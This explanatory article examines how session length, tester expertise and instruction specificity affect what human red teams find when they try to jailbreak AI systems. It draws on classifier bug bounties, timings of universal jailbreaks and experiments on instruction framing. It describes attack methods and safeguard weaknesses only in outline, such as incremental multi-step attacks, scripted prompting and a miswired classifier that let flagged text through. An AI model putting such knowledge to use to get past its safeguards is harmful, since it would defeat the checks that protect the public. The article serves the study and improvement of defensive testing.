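# How session design and tester expertise shape what human red teams find in AI systems

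## What is a human red team, and what counts as a finding?

A human red team is a group of people who deliberately try to make an AI system produce harmful or forbidden behaviour, so that its developer can measure the problem or fix it. A tester typically opens a conversation with a chatbot, asks for something it should refuse, reads the reply and tries again another way. The tester is trying to get past the system's safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. An input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent is a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak is a single input that works across most harmful requests in a category. Developers often describe the exercise in a system card, the document they publish with a model to explain its testing, risks and safeguards.

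In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues divide a typical exercise into four steps. Organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to draw out undesirable behaviour, and analyse the results to correct the system and test later ones. The organisers also set the scope, which is the harms, systems and methods they instruct testers to cover or avoid. They decide whom to invite and how long a session lasts, a session being one continuous period in which a tester attacks a system under set rules. The results depend on these decisions as well as on the model.

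### From war games to language models

The term "red team" comes from military exercises. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted a tabletop war game in which blue pieces stood for its own forces and red for the enemy, as Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) recount in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, kept the colours in its Cold War simulations for the US government, with red for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators play the attacker against classified computer systems. Network security has used red teams ever since. They examine an organisation's technology, staff and procedures together, and Singh and colleagues distinguish this from penetration testing, which measures the risks in a particular target.

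Microsoft set up a red team for AI in 2018, but attacking language models through conversation became a research method only around 2020 and 2021. For *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online) chatted with a bot, tried to goad it into unsafe replies and marked each reply as safe or unsafe. In 2022 OpenAI published an expert-led assessment of its image generator DALL·E 2. That year Anthropic also published *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), a much larger exercise that collected 38,961 attacks from 324 US crowdworkers. In 2023 the hacker conference DEF CON invited its visitors to attack models from eight developers.

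Georgetown University's technology policy centre CSET (2024) reports that by the 2024 conference, most people there used "AI red-teaming" to mean testing a language model by prompting it. This is much narrower than what network security specialists mean by the term, but it is the sense that applies to most of the evidence on human testers.

### Who takes part

Crowdworkers are cheap and numerous. Anthropic paid most of its testers between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations, and did not know what professional knowledge they had. Members of the public take part through competitions. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes one in its post *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents, which are systems that use tools and act for a user, and at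 least one attempt succeeded against each of the 13 models. *Reality Check* (2025) argues for public testing because ordinary participants may expose failures that experts would not anticipate, for instance across cultures and languages.

Professional attackers work inside AI companies or for specialist firms. They may still be new to red teaming. More than half of the 17 people interviewed in China for *Organization Matters* (2025), a group that included researchers and managers as well as testers, had been in the field for under a year. Subject experts come from the field in which the harm would occur. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, mention knowledge of regional politics, law and medicine, and describe scientists who assessed how well the o1 models could develop biological experiment protocols.

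Testers bring two abilities. Attack skill is a practised ability to make AI systems fail, whatever the subject. Subject expertise is professional knowledge of a field, such as medicine or virology. A virologist may know which answer would be dangerous but never get the model to give it. A skilled attacker may get an answer without knowing whether it is correct. Ganguli and colleagues ran into this second problem when some of their crowdworkers asked for help with weapons or drugs, because nobody could assess the harm in the replies without knowing the chemistry.

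### When a failure becomes a finding

A finding is a distinct failure that a tester has shown and a reviewer has accepted. Reviewers disagree about which attacks succeeded. Anthropic's crowdworkers rated about 35% of their own attacks as successful. The researchers then gave 1,000 of the transcripts to three further raters each and measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure.

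The way ambiguous attempts are counted can change a result a great deal. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 participants made 82 attempts, of which 52 were successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 ambiguous. The success rate is 63% if the ambiguous attempts count as failures and 80% if they count as successes. More careful raters would narrow such gaps but probably not close them. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners and concluded that people construct harmfulness when they choose prompts, categories and metrics, rather than discovering it as a fixed property.

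Showing a failure is also difficult because a language model can answer the same input differently each time, so one bad reply may be a fluke. The organisers of the 2024 DEF CON exercise therefore required participants to demonstrate behaviour that significantly violated the model's published description, and to prove that their input was statistically likely to produce it. Judges read every report by hand, which took the whole weekend.

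A red team also has to decide which findings are distinct. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers, who earned more the faster they worked, reused one template with small substitutions, so many of their attacks were essentially the same. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) suggests a convention from network security, which has one public catalogue for types of weakness and another for individual vulnerabilities. Under this convention, an AI flaw that nobody can patch would be a class, and each specific attack that uses it would be an instance. One class can have an almost unlimited number of instances, so a count of findings means little until the team explains whether it counted classes or instances.

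### Four measures that can disagree

Attack success rate is the share of attempts that a judge counts as having produced the unwanted behaviour. The number of distinct findings is how many different failures the team established. Severity is how much harm a failure could do. OpenAI asks its external testers to give each finding a risk level, such as low, medium or high, and to note how they decided. Time to first finding is how long a tester works before the first accepted failure of a given kind.

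Working time is easy to confuse with calendar time. *AIRTBench* (2025), which compares human operators with AI agents on security challenges, reports an average human solving time of 2,439.9 hours for one challenge, which would be more than 100 days of nonstop work. The figure presumably includes all the time between opening the challenge and solving it, so it is a poor measure of effort.

Suppose that two teams each make 100 attempts against the same model. All the numbers here are invented.

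| Measure | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 40% | 12% |
| Distinct findings (kinds of failure) | 1 | 9 |
| Most severe finding | Low | High |
| Time to first finding of any kind | 10 minutes | 3 hours |

Team A looks more than three times as effective as Team B on the first row, but it found only one minor problem, while Team B failed 88 times and found nine separate problems. Team A's results are more useful to a developer who wants to know how easily a casual user could trigger a known fault. A developer about to release the model would find Team B's list more useful.

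Overlap is the share of findings that both teams made. If Team A's single kind of failure is also among Team B's nine, the overlap is one in nine. Coverage is the share of the system's real failures, within the stated scope, that testing has found. Neither team knows its coverage. Team B's coverage is 30% if the model has 30 kinds of failure and 3% if it has 300, but the team's records would look identical in both cases. A coverage claim is a statement, open or implied, that testing was broad enough for the absence of findings to mean safety. A success rate, whether high or low, cannot support such a claim by itself.

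### Why success rates from different exercises often cannot be compared

Most readers still compare success rates, since they are single numbers and look alike. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an observed rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack reaches its goal. That probability is defined only once someone specifies what counts as success, which harmful goals the attackers pursue and under what conditions they work. Two rates can be compared if the underlying probabilities are themselves comparable (conceptual coherence) and each rate measures its own probability accurately (measurement validity).

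Their main example of incoherence is a published comparison of two automated jailbreak methods, with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The method with the higher rate drew 392 replies to each harmful request and kept the most promising, while the other drew only one. If a request has a chance *p* of succeeding on any single try, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. For a request that works one time in a hundred, 392 tries give 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. Much of the gap between the two methods may therefore come from the difference in the number of tries.

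The same arithmetic applies to people. If each of a tester's tries has an independent 2% chance of success, 20 tries in a short session give a 33% chance of reaching the goal, and 200 tries in a longer one give a 98% chance, with no change in the model or the tester's skill. An exercise that scores each goal as reached or missed will therefore report a higher success rate just because it ran longer.

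Validity can fail at the requests or at the judge. When Chouldechova and colleagues inspected ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities from another study, they found only one that clearly broke OpenAI's policy if the model complied. Judges bring in a subtler error. Write α for the true success probability, TPR for the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR for the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. The rate one should expect to observe is

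TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

A judge that is right on 80% of replies from each of two systems can still make one look safer when attacks succeed half the time on both. If the judge recognises 90% of successful attacks on the first system and wrongly counts 30% of failed ones as successes, the observed success rate is 60%. If those figures are 76% and 16% on the second system, the observed rate is 46%.

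The paper exempts red teaming that serves as an existence proof. One accepted finding shows that a failure exists, regardless of how often it occurs, and many human red teams aim only to show this.

### Time and expertise usually vary together

Past exercises make it difficult to tell whether long sessions or expert testers matter more, because expert teams also had more time. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed 104 research papers and six exercises, most of them run by companies. Crowdworkers had roughly 30 to 50 minutes per task, and visitors to a live event could complete only one task. Teams of subject experts had fewer limits on time and computing power, and sometimes attacked versions of the model without safeguards. In two of the six exercises, red teaming lasted six or seven months.

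The crowds tended to stay with harms that were quick to produce, while the experts explored other risks in more detail. Expertise may explain the difference, but so may the experts' extra time and, in some cases, easier target. A crowd with generous time and open-ended instructions would have helped to separate these explanations, but none of the survey's six cases included one.

### How far to trust each kind of evidence

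Randomised comparisons of testers deserve the most trust. Organisers assign testers at random to, say, two or ten hours of work and keep the model, instructions and judge the same, so any difference in findings beyond what chance would produce must come from the time. Ganguli and colleagues randomly assigned testers to models, which supports their comparison of models but not comparisons between testers. Small samples also make results less reliable. The user study in *PersonaTeaming* (2026) had only 11 practitioners because experienced ones were extremely hard to recruit. All of them tried three ways of working in the same order, so practice or tiredness could be mistaken for an effect of the method. The paper calls for a larger, controlled experiment.

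Comparisons within a single exercise, without random assignment, are the next best evidence. All testers face the same rules, but they choose how much work to do. About 15% of Anthropic's crowdworkers made about 80% of the attacks, and these testers may differ from the rest in skill, motivation or willingness to reuse a template. A link between effort and success in such data is therefore useful to know about but could have several explanations.

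Experiments from software testing and network security can fill gaps where nobody has run the study on AI. They involve people searching for real faults under time pressure and with limited attention, so they bear on questions such as fatigue. However, an ordinary software bug tends to come from a specific, isolated mistake, whereas a language model's failures can be erratic and hard to explain. Effects found in these experiments may well have the same direction in AI red teaming, but not necessarily the same size.

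Simulations with AI attackers allow tight control and very large samples. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, ran 22,500 attacks while varying only the instructions and the target. Such a study shows only how AI attackers respond. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that automated approaches did better on most challenges, especially those that rewarded systematic exploration, while people working by hand sometimes did better when a challenge needed a novel idea. Simulations are a good source of hypotheses about human testers, but they are weak evidence for those hypotheses and can't be used to study boredom or fatigue.

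Comparisons between exercises are least reliable when the model changed along with the team. In the competition that CAISI analysed, the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models under the same rules. If a developer's second exercise uses more expert testers on a newer model and turns up fewer failures, the safeguards may be better, or the new testers may have missed failures that the old ones would have caught.

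## How does the time allowed change what is found?

Some failures take minutes to find and others take days, so the length of a session limits what a red team can report. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, describes attacks on two systems released six months apart. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both, but it took them 10 minutes on the older system and more than 7 hours on the newer one.

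### What differed besides time

Experts carried out both tests, which concerned biological misuse and produced attacks that worked about equally well. On the older system, however, the tester only had to find and apply a weakness that was already public, while on the newer one the tester had to develop a new attack. The 10 minutes therefore leave out the time other people had spent discovering the weakness, whereas the 7 hours include the discovery. If the public attack had still worked on the newer system, the institute might have reported a time in minutes for that one too.

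The defences had also changed. The institute credits the progress to extra layers of safeguards at several companies, such as real-time monitoring, and to more work on finding and fixing universal jailbreaks. It found little sign that more capable models resist attacks better without such efforts.

The forty-fold gap comes from comparing two systems on one kind of request. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given as head of the institute's red team, calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". One model took the team about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm, so changing the harm tested could by itself produce a thirty-fold difference. Recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to 5 hours.

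The institute expects a novice to need far longer than 7 hours to develop a similar attack. It measures success by whether the model complies, and it warns that a compliant answer may still be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies's team more recently got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT chatbot in about six hours. The harm was different from the one in the 7-hour test, and the attackers' methods probably were too, so the shorter time doesn't show that safeguards had weakened. The same article describes researchers using a program to send thousands of automated prompts to another chatbot, which allows far more attempts per hour than typing. Davies adds that attackers have become more sophisticated each time defenders have made progress, so the institute's testers may achieve more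 in an hour in 2026 than they did in 2024.

Cost is another way to measure effort. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions, and the estimated costs differed by more than a hundredfold. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. This comparison is fairer than one between separate exercises, but a spending limit works much like a time limit, so the result doesn't rule out a jailbreak that costs $20,000 to develop.

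### Why a time limit hides slow findings

Suppose that a tester has the same small chance of success in every minute, however long they have already worked. Time to first finding then follows what statisticians call an exponential distribution. If the mean time is *m*, the chance of success within a session of length *t* is

1 − e^(−*t*/*m*).

Suppose a red team gives each model one 50-minute session. If a weakness takes an average of 10 minutes to find, the team will find it more than 99% of the time. If the average is 7 hours, the team will find it about 11% of the time.

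A tester who stops at the mean time of 7 hours still has a 37% chance of missing the slower weakness. Reaching a 90% chance of finding it takes about 16 hours, and reaching 99% takes about twice as long, 32 hours.

These figures depend on 7 hours being the average time, but the institute reported only one time for that system. Under the same exponential assumption, a single observed time of 7 hours is compatible with any mean from about 2 hours to about 276 hours, at 95% confidence. The chance of success in 50 minutes could then be anywhere from 0.3% to 36%. Timing several experts as they independently attack the same system would narrow this range considerably.

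The time limit also affects comparisons between models. In the example, 50-minute sessions give success rates of 99% and 11%, so the second model looks about nine times as safe. Over 32 hours, the rates are close to 100% and 99%, and the two models look the same. Both models have a weakness, but testers find the first model's more quickly. A red team can report both findings if it records the time of each success and which sessions ended without one.

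### When short sessions do not add up to a long one

Twenty separate 50-minute sessions contain 1,000 minutes of work, or almost 17 hours. If the mean time to success is 7 hours, the chance that at least one session succeeds is about 91%, the same as for one tester who works for 1,000 minutes. This is the best case for short sessions, and it assumes that earlier work does not help, so each minute has the same chance of success no matter who is testing.

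Testers develop many attacks in stages. They notice how the system responds, build a partial attack, and improve it until it works across a whole category of requests. If a new person takes over after 50 minutes and starts again, that progress is lost. The table shows how much this could matter if every attack takes 7 hours on average, the tester must complete the steps in order, and each step takes equally long on average.

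| How the attack comes about | One 50-minute session | Twenty sessions, each starting afresh | 1,000 minutes with progress kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single lucky discovery | 11% | 91% | 91% |
| Two steps | 2% | 39% | 95% |
| Seven steps | Less than 0.01% | 0.05% | 99.7% |

Testers would almost never find the seven-step attack in twenty short sessions, but would almost always find it in the same amount of continuous work. Real attacks probably fall between these cases, because even a newcomer brings some experience.

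Breaks do little harm if testers can continue from earlier work. A tester who keeps notes and returns to the same system the next day belongs in the last column, as does a team that passes on its partial results. Nobody could work well for 17 hours without stopping, so breaks may help a tired tester. An organiser who can offer only short sessions could therefore invite the same people back or show new testers what earlier ones tried.

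Short sessions also spend a larger share of the total time on getting started. If every tester spends the first 20 minutes learning the task and the interface, twenty 50-minute sessions leave only 10 hours for attacks. This lowers the chance of even the single lucky discovery from 91% to 76%.

Many short sessions have an advantage, however, because they involve more people, and some testers might never find a given failure no matter how long they worked. Suppose that only half of all testers could find the single-discovery weakness, and that those who could would need 7 hours on average. Twenty people with 50 minutes each would then have a 68% chance of finding it, while one randomly chosen person with 1,000 minutes would have only a 45% chance. Long sessions are still better suited to attacks that one person must build.

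### Two months in private and a week in public

The AI company Anthropic ran two large exercises that show how hard these effects are to separate. Both tested constitutional classifiers, which are AI models that monitor conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and block harmful content. Anthropic trains the classifiers on examples generated from a written list of what is allowed and forbidden.

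*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the closed exercise, which was a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the flaws they report. Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, most of whom had some experience of jailbreaking. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

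In February 2025, Anthropic ran a second exercise by opening a demonstration to the public for a week. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports the results.

| | Closed bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Two months | One week |
| Participants | About 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated working time | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
| Average per participant | 26 hours | 11 hours |
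| Forbidden questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Largest advertised reward | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline case |

In the closed exercise, none of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail given by a model without safeguards. Nine reports met that standard on more than six questions. When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report met the standard on more than five questions, and the most successful participant reached six by combining several reports. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak because Anthropic had connected the classifiers incorrectly, which let some text through after a classifier had flagged it.

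The number of hours testers worked is an uncertain estimate. Sharma and colleagues divided the usage logs into blocks of time and counted a block as work if the tester sent at least one query in it. They chose the block length by comparing the logs with the hours that 69 participants reported in a survey, and they warn that people may have overstated their hours. The 90% confidence interval for the total runs from 3,242 to 7,417 hours, or an average of 18 to 41 hours per participant.

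The defended system changed between the two exercises, so the table does not show that a public crowd did in a week what selected testers could not do in two months. The prototype in the closed exercise refused about 44% of ordinary traffic from Anthropic's chatbot, which made it very hard to attack but impractical to sell. Anthropic then developed a version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, and the public demonstration apparently used this newer approach. The universal jailbreak might therefore not have worked on the prototype.

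The rules had changed too. Participants in the closed exercise could usually submit a report once and try again once after feedback. Those in the demonstration could check their answers with an automated grader as they worked, which Anthropic considers much faster feedback than a real attacker would get. The participant counts also differ in meaning. The demonstration's 339 participants seem to be those who passed at least the first question, since exactly 339 people passed it.

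The timing within the demonstration is more informative, because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did so on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. If the event had lasted only five days, Anthropic would have reported that hundreds of people had tried and none had succeeded.

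This pattern does not fit the lottery model well. If each success had been equally likely to come at any time in the week, the chance of all four falling in the last two days would have been (2/7)^4, or less than 1%. Participants may have built their attacks gradually, with several finishing at about the same time. Or the rewards of $10,000 and $20,000, which Anthropic announced only on the third day, may have attracted stronger attackers or persuaded people to continue. Four successes are too few to tell, especially as the pattern became apparent only afterwards.

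### How long later attacks took

Anthropic continued to pay testers as it redesigned the classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs. Testers again tried to get answers to eight questions, and the highest reward was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the round. The paper calls an attack high-risk if it answers more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

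| Design | Attempts | High-risk attacks | High-risk attacks per million attempts | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| Single classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | None in the bounty |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | None |

Testers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of the four attacks that answered every question on the earlier design. The one such attack on the single classifier took 100 hours. The average participant in the original closed bounty worked for about 26 hours in total. The prototype was a different system, and some people must have worked much longer than average, but even a total of several thousand hours can include very few people who worked long enough to build a 100-hour attack.

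Discovery times for the two newest designs are not directly comparable with these figures. High-risk attacks on the two-stage version took 33 hours on average, and the only one on the production version took 30 hours, but none of them got the system to answer all eight questions. Anthropic had also replaced four of the questions, given testers sample questions with marking criteria, and shifted the rewards towards more universal attacks. These differences could change how long an attack takes, even against an identical system.

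Because some designs received much more testing than others, Cunningham and colleagues sensibly prefer to compare the number of high-risk attacks per attempt. But comparing rates this way again requires assuming that every attempt has the same chance of success, as in a lottery. If attacks take shape over weeks, the first 100,000 attempts in a round should produce fewer successes than the next 100,000, and a design that received less testing will look safer than it is. The production version had the fewest attempts and the lowest rate of high-risk attacks.

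The small number of high-risk attacks is another reason for caution. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 such attacks on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The production version is probably harder to attack than the earlier design, especially since the two designs in between also had lower rates. The evidence that it is harder to attack than the two-stage version is much weaker, because that version's rate would produce only 1.7 attacks on average.

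Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production version and averaged about 114 attempts an hour, or one every 32 seconds. This rate suggests that some of them used scripts or other tools. An hour of work in this exercise is therefore quite different from an hour in which someone types prompts and reads every reply.

The hours spent in one programme are also a limited guide to what other attackers can find. Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version in 569,000 attempts. Expert attackers outside the bounty did find some, although Cunningham and colleagues note that they needed substantial effort and automated tools. With more time, the bounty's participants might have found the same attacks, or the experts' skill and tools may have been essential.

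### Calendar time before a release

A developer about to release a model has to plan for calendar time as well as working hours, because adding testers only partly makes up for a short testing period. Anthropic's demonstration collected more than three quarters as many hours of testing as the closed bounty in about an eighth of the calendar time. But someone who works 40 hours a week needs two and a half weeks to develop a 100-hour attack. If the developer allows one week, testers will probably not find such an attack, however many there are, unless they can divide the work or automate part of it.

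Developers also need time to respond to what testers find. Davies describes the institute's work with OpenAI and Anthropic as finding attacks, reporting them and then helping to fix them. Each fix changes the system slightly, so earlier testing only partly applies to the new version. Someone has to check that the original attack no longer works and then look for new ones. A developer that spends its whole testing period on one long search has no time left for retesting.

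Testers who receive an early version face a similar problem. The connection mistake in Anthropic's closed bounty was unrelated to the quality of the classifiers, and testing the classifiers alone would have missed it. Cunningham and colleagues also found faults in the surrounding software that worked as jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the complete system. A month on an unfinished version may therefore be less useful than a few days on the one customers will receive, at least for this kind of fault.

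Attackers can continue for as long as they like after release, but they work under different conditions from testers. Anthropic points out that in real use it could watch for people who repeatedly trigger the classifiers, and could update its defences during an attack. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI similarly expects that someone trying to cause severe biological harm would need repeated help over many steps, so frequent refusals and bans would slow them down. It expects serious cyberattacks to take dozens to hundreds of exchanges, and if each exchange needed its own jailbreak, the attacker would need far more effort. Seven uninterrupted hours in a test could therefore correspond to a much longer period for an attacker who keeps losing accounts. A universal jailbreak that avoids detection would remove most of this delay, which is why both companies concentrate on finding such attacks.

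Dates in public reports are a poor guide to how much testing took place. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, reported a pause about a month before the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, after the model had triggered safety protocols. In a month, a single expert could spend well over 100 hours on an attack, or a large group could spend thousands. But engineers could also spend most of that month rebuilding a safeguard, leaving testers only the last few days to attack it.

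## What do narrow and open instructions find and miss?

An open instruction lets testers pursue any harm they can think of. In 2022, for example, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to make its chatbot "behave badly" and left the rest largely to them. A narrow instruction fixes the harm in advance, and sometimes the task or method too. In its later closed bounty, Anthropic asked testers for answers to ten particular questions about weapons.

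Narrow instructions are more common, at least in published work. For their 2026 study of framing, Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of which used human testers. Of those 38, they list 21 that named specific categories of harm and five that left the choice open.

They found thirteen dimensions on which instructions differ. Four concern the text itself: how specific it is, how long it is, whether it gives examples and whether it defines harm. The other nine describe the exercise around it:

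- the testers' expertise
- the system under attack and how testers reach it
- the rules on permitted behaviour
- the tester's role
- the way reviewers judge success
- the format of reports
- limits on time and resources
- whether people work at the same time
- the rewards on offer.

Red-teaming exercises vary widely in the time and instructions they give testers. Human testers had anywhere from 30 minutes to two weeks. They are often given limits, such as a ban on destructive actions, while AI attackers are often told to ignore ethical constraints. Two exercises that test the same system for the same kind of harm may therefore have little else in common.

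### An experiment with AI attackers

Feffer and colleagues then measured how much the instructions matter when the attacker stays the same. They took five real sets of instructions for human testers, from exercises by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. They used an AI model to rewrite each set to cover three types of harm at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the least specific version named only that category, the middle one named loss of life, and the most specific added a request for instructions to make a particular poison.

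This produced 45 instruction sets. An AI attacker, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attacks from each, refined them automatically and tried them on five models with downloadable weights. Another AI model judged the replies. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave valid results.

| Type of harm | Success with low specificity | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
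| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

The overall differences are small, and they combine opposite patterns across types of harm. More detailed instructions lowered the success rate for autonomy and physical harm, but the most detailed ones worked best for psychological harm. The rate fell most for physical harm on GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, from 13.9% to about 5%. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe harm triggers refusals that vaguer requests avoid.

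An attacker with a vague instruction can also choose an easier harm. "Physical harm" includes minor injuries and damage to property, so the higher success rate may come partly from milder requests. In the autonomy instructions, even the subject changes, from people's ability to make their own decisions in the broad version to copyright in the two more specific ones. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of detail from the effect of asking for something different. It also counts successful attacks rather than distinct failures, so it doesn't show whether broad instructions reveal more kinds of harm.

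Instructions with examples had a success rate of 21.7%, compared with 14.4% for those without. Instructions that defined the harm had a lower success rate than those that didn't (15.1% compared with 18.7%). Short and long instructions had higher success rates (18.0% and 19.2%) than medium ones (14.9%).

The researchers observed these three features in the instructions rather than assigning them. Only two of the five original sets contained examples and only two contained definitions, and the UK institute's set contained both. Each comparison is therefore between two documents and three others that differ in many ways. When a stronger, proprietary AI model wrote the attacks, the main statistical test no longer showed a clear effect of examples or definitions. The effects became clear again only after the researchers removed an adjustment for other differences between the five sets. Without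 that adjustment, the analysis treats thousands of attacks from five documents almost as if they were independent evidence. The evidence for an effect of examples is suggestive, and the evidence for definitions is weaker.

Feffer and colleagues also compare how much the type of harm and the target model affect the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). A typical difference between types of harm multiplied the odds by about 1.24, and a typical difference between target models multiplied them by about 1.31. These differences would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. They conclude that what testers look for matters nearly as much as which model they attack.

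That near-equality depends on the five models being about equally easy to attack. Adding a much better defended proprietary model increased the spread between models so much that the figure of 1.31 would become about 5.7. The choice of harm still matters, but much less than whether the model is weakly or strongly defended.

People may respond differently from these AI attackers. The paper suggests that definitions lower the success rate because they trigger safety refusals, but a person who reads the same definition may just understand the task better. The AI attacker also decided what to ask for before it saw any replies, while a person can change goals mid-conversation when a reply suggests something more promising.

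### What crowdworkers attacked when they could choose

In Anthropic's 2022 exercise, Ganguli and colleagues gave testers an open brief. They offered four example topics but encouraged testers to invent their own, be creative and avoid obvious profanity, and they let testers decide what counted as harmful. Before each conversation, testers wrote a short description of their plan. After each message, they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, which gave them two chances per message to catch a failure. Most conversations lasted one to four turns.

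About 50 of the crowdworkers made most of the attacks, so the data mainly reflect what those people thought of trying.

Reviewers labelled 1,000 of the attacks, giving each up to two of 20 topics. The most common were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and unethical but non-violent behaviour such as lying. Self-harm, terrorism and child abuse were less common. The most common topics resemble the examples in the instructions, which included stereotypes about other cultures, offensive remarks and help with a crime. The examples may have led testers to these topics, or testers may have chosen them anyway. A comparison group that saw no examples would have helped to show which.

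None of the attacks tried to get the models to write harmful code, although the models had learned partly from Python code. Ganguli and colleagues could have mentioned code in the instructions, but they preferred to be less prescriptive to encourage creativity. They say it is unclear how to strike the right balance. Anthropic staff who tested the models informally found successful types of attack that were missing from the crowdworkers' data.

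The almost 39,000 attacks left at least two gaps, but the open brief may not be the only cause. Staff knew the models better than crowdworkers did, and the researchers think a group with more subject experts might have tried attacks involving code. The reviewers also often used the label "Other", which suggests some testers went beyond the harms the researchers had listed. The models in this exercise are long obsolete, but the way people choose topics may not have changed much.

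### Giving each tester a specific combination

Google DeepMind took the opposite approach. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, describe a program that generated a new instruction for each conversation, with up to five parts:

- a rule for the model to break, from the company's safety policy
- how aggressively to attack
- a type of use, such as searching for information
- a topic, which the tester chose before starting
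- for hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group to target.

In January 2024, 225 testers held 8,360 conversations with a DeepMind model, averaging about 16 turns per conversation. DeepMind paid them for their time rather than per task, so they had no financial reason to rush or reuse a template.

To see how widely the attacks ranged, Weidinger and colleagues took up to 4,000 conversations from each of STAR, Anthropic's 2022 data and the 2023 DEF CON exercise. They added real conversations in which users had flagged the model's behaviour as undesirable. Software then grouped all the conversations by meaning into 20 clusters. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts.

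| Topic of conversation | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias, women | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Racism | 2% | 2% | 16% | 2% |
| Medicine and wellness | 4% | 4% | 14% | 4% |
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | Under 1% |
| Personal and financial data | 3% | 13% | Under 1% | 1% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | Under 1% | 1% | 30% |
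| Image analysis and software | Under 1% | Under 1% | None | 13% |
| *Three largest topics together* | 52% | 43% | 56% | 55% |

The three largest topics in STAR account for 56% of its conversations, slightly more than in Anthropic's data and clearly more than at DEF CON, so STAR's testers did not spread their attacks more evenly over harms in general. Unlike in the other two exercises, though, the organisers had chosen where the attacks would concentrate. The paper concludes that open instructions do not provide broader coverage than structured ones, which seems fair for Anthropic's exercise but less so for DEF CON's.

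Coverage was much more even within the area that DeepMind chose. Testers targeted each combination of race and gender about equally often, except for a few groups from which the researchers could not recruit enough participants. This let the researchers find a pattern that they could not have seen in a single conversation. The model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men, although neither race nor gender alone made a significant difference. Testers with an open brief might have found such stereotypes, but probably too few to compare the groups.

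This kind of detail needs a lot of data. If each of the five parts had five options, there would be 3,125 combinations, and 8,360 conversations would average fewer than three per combination. Weidinger and colleagues also limited the instructions to five parts because testers can keep only so much in mind.

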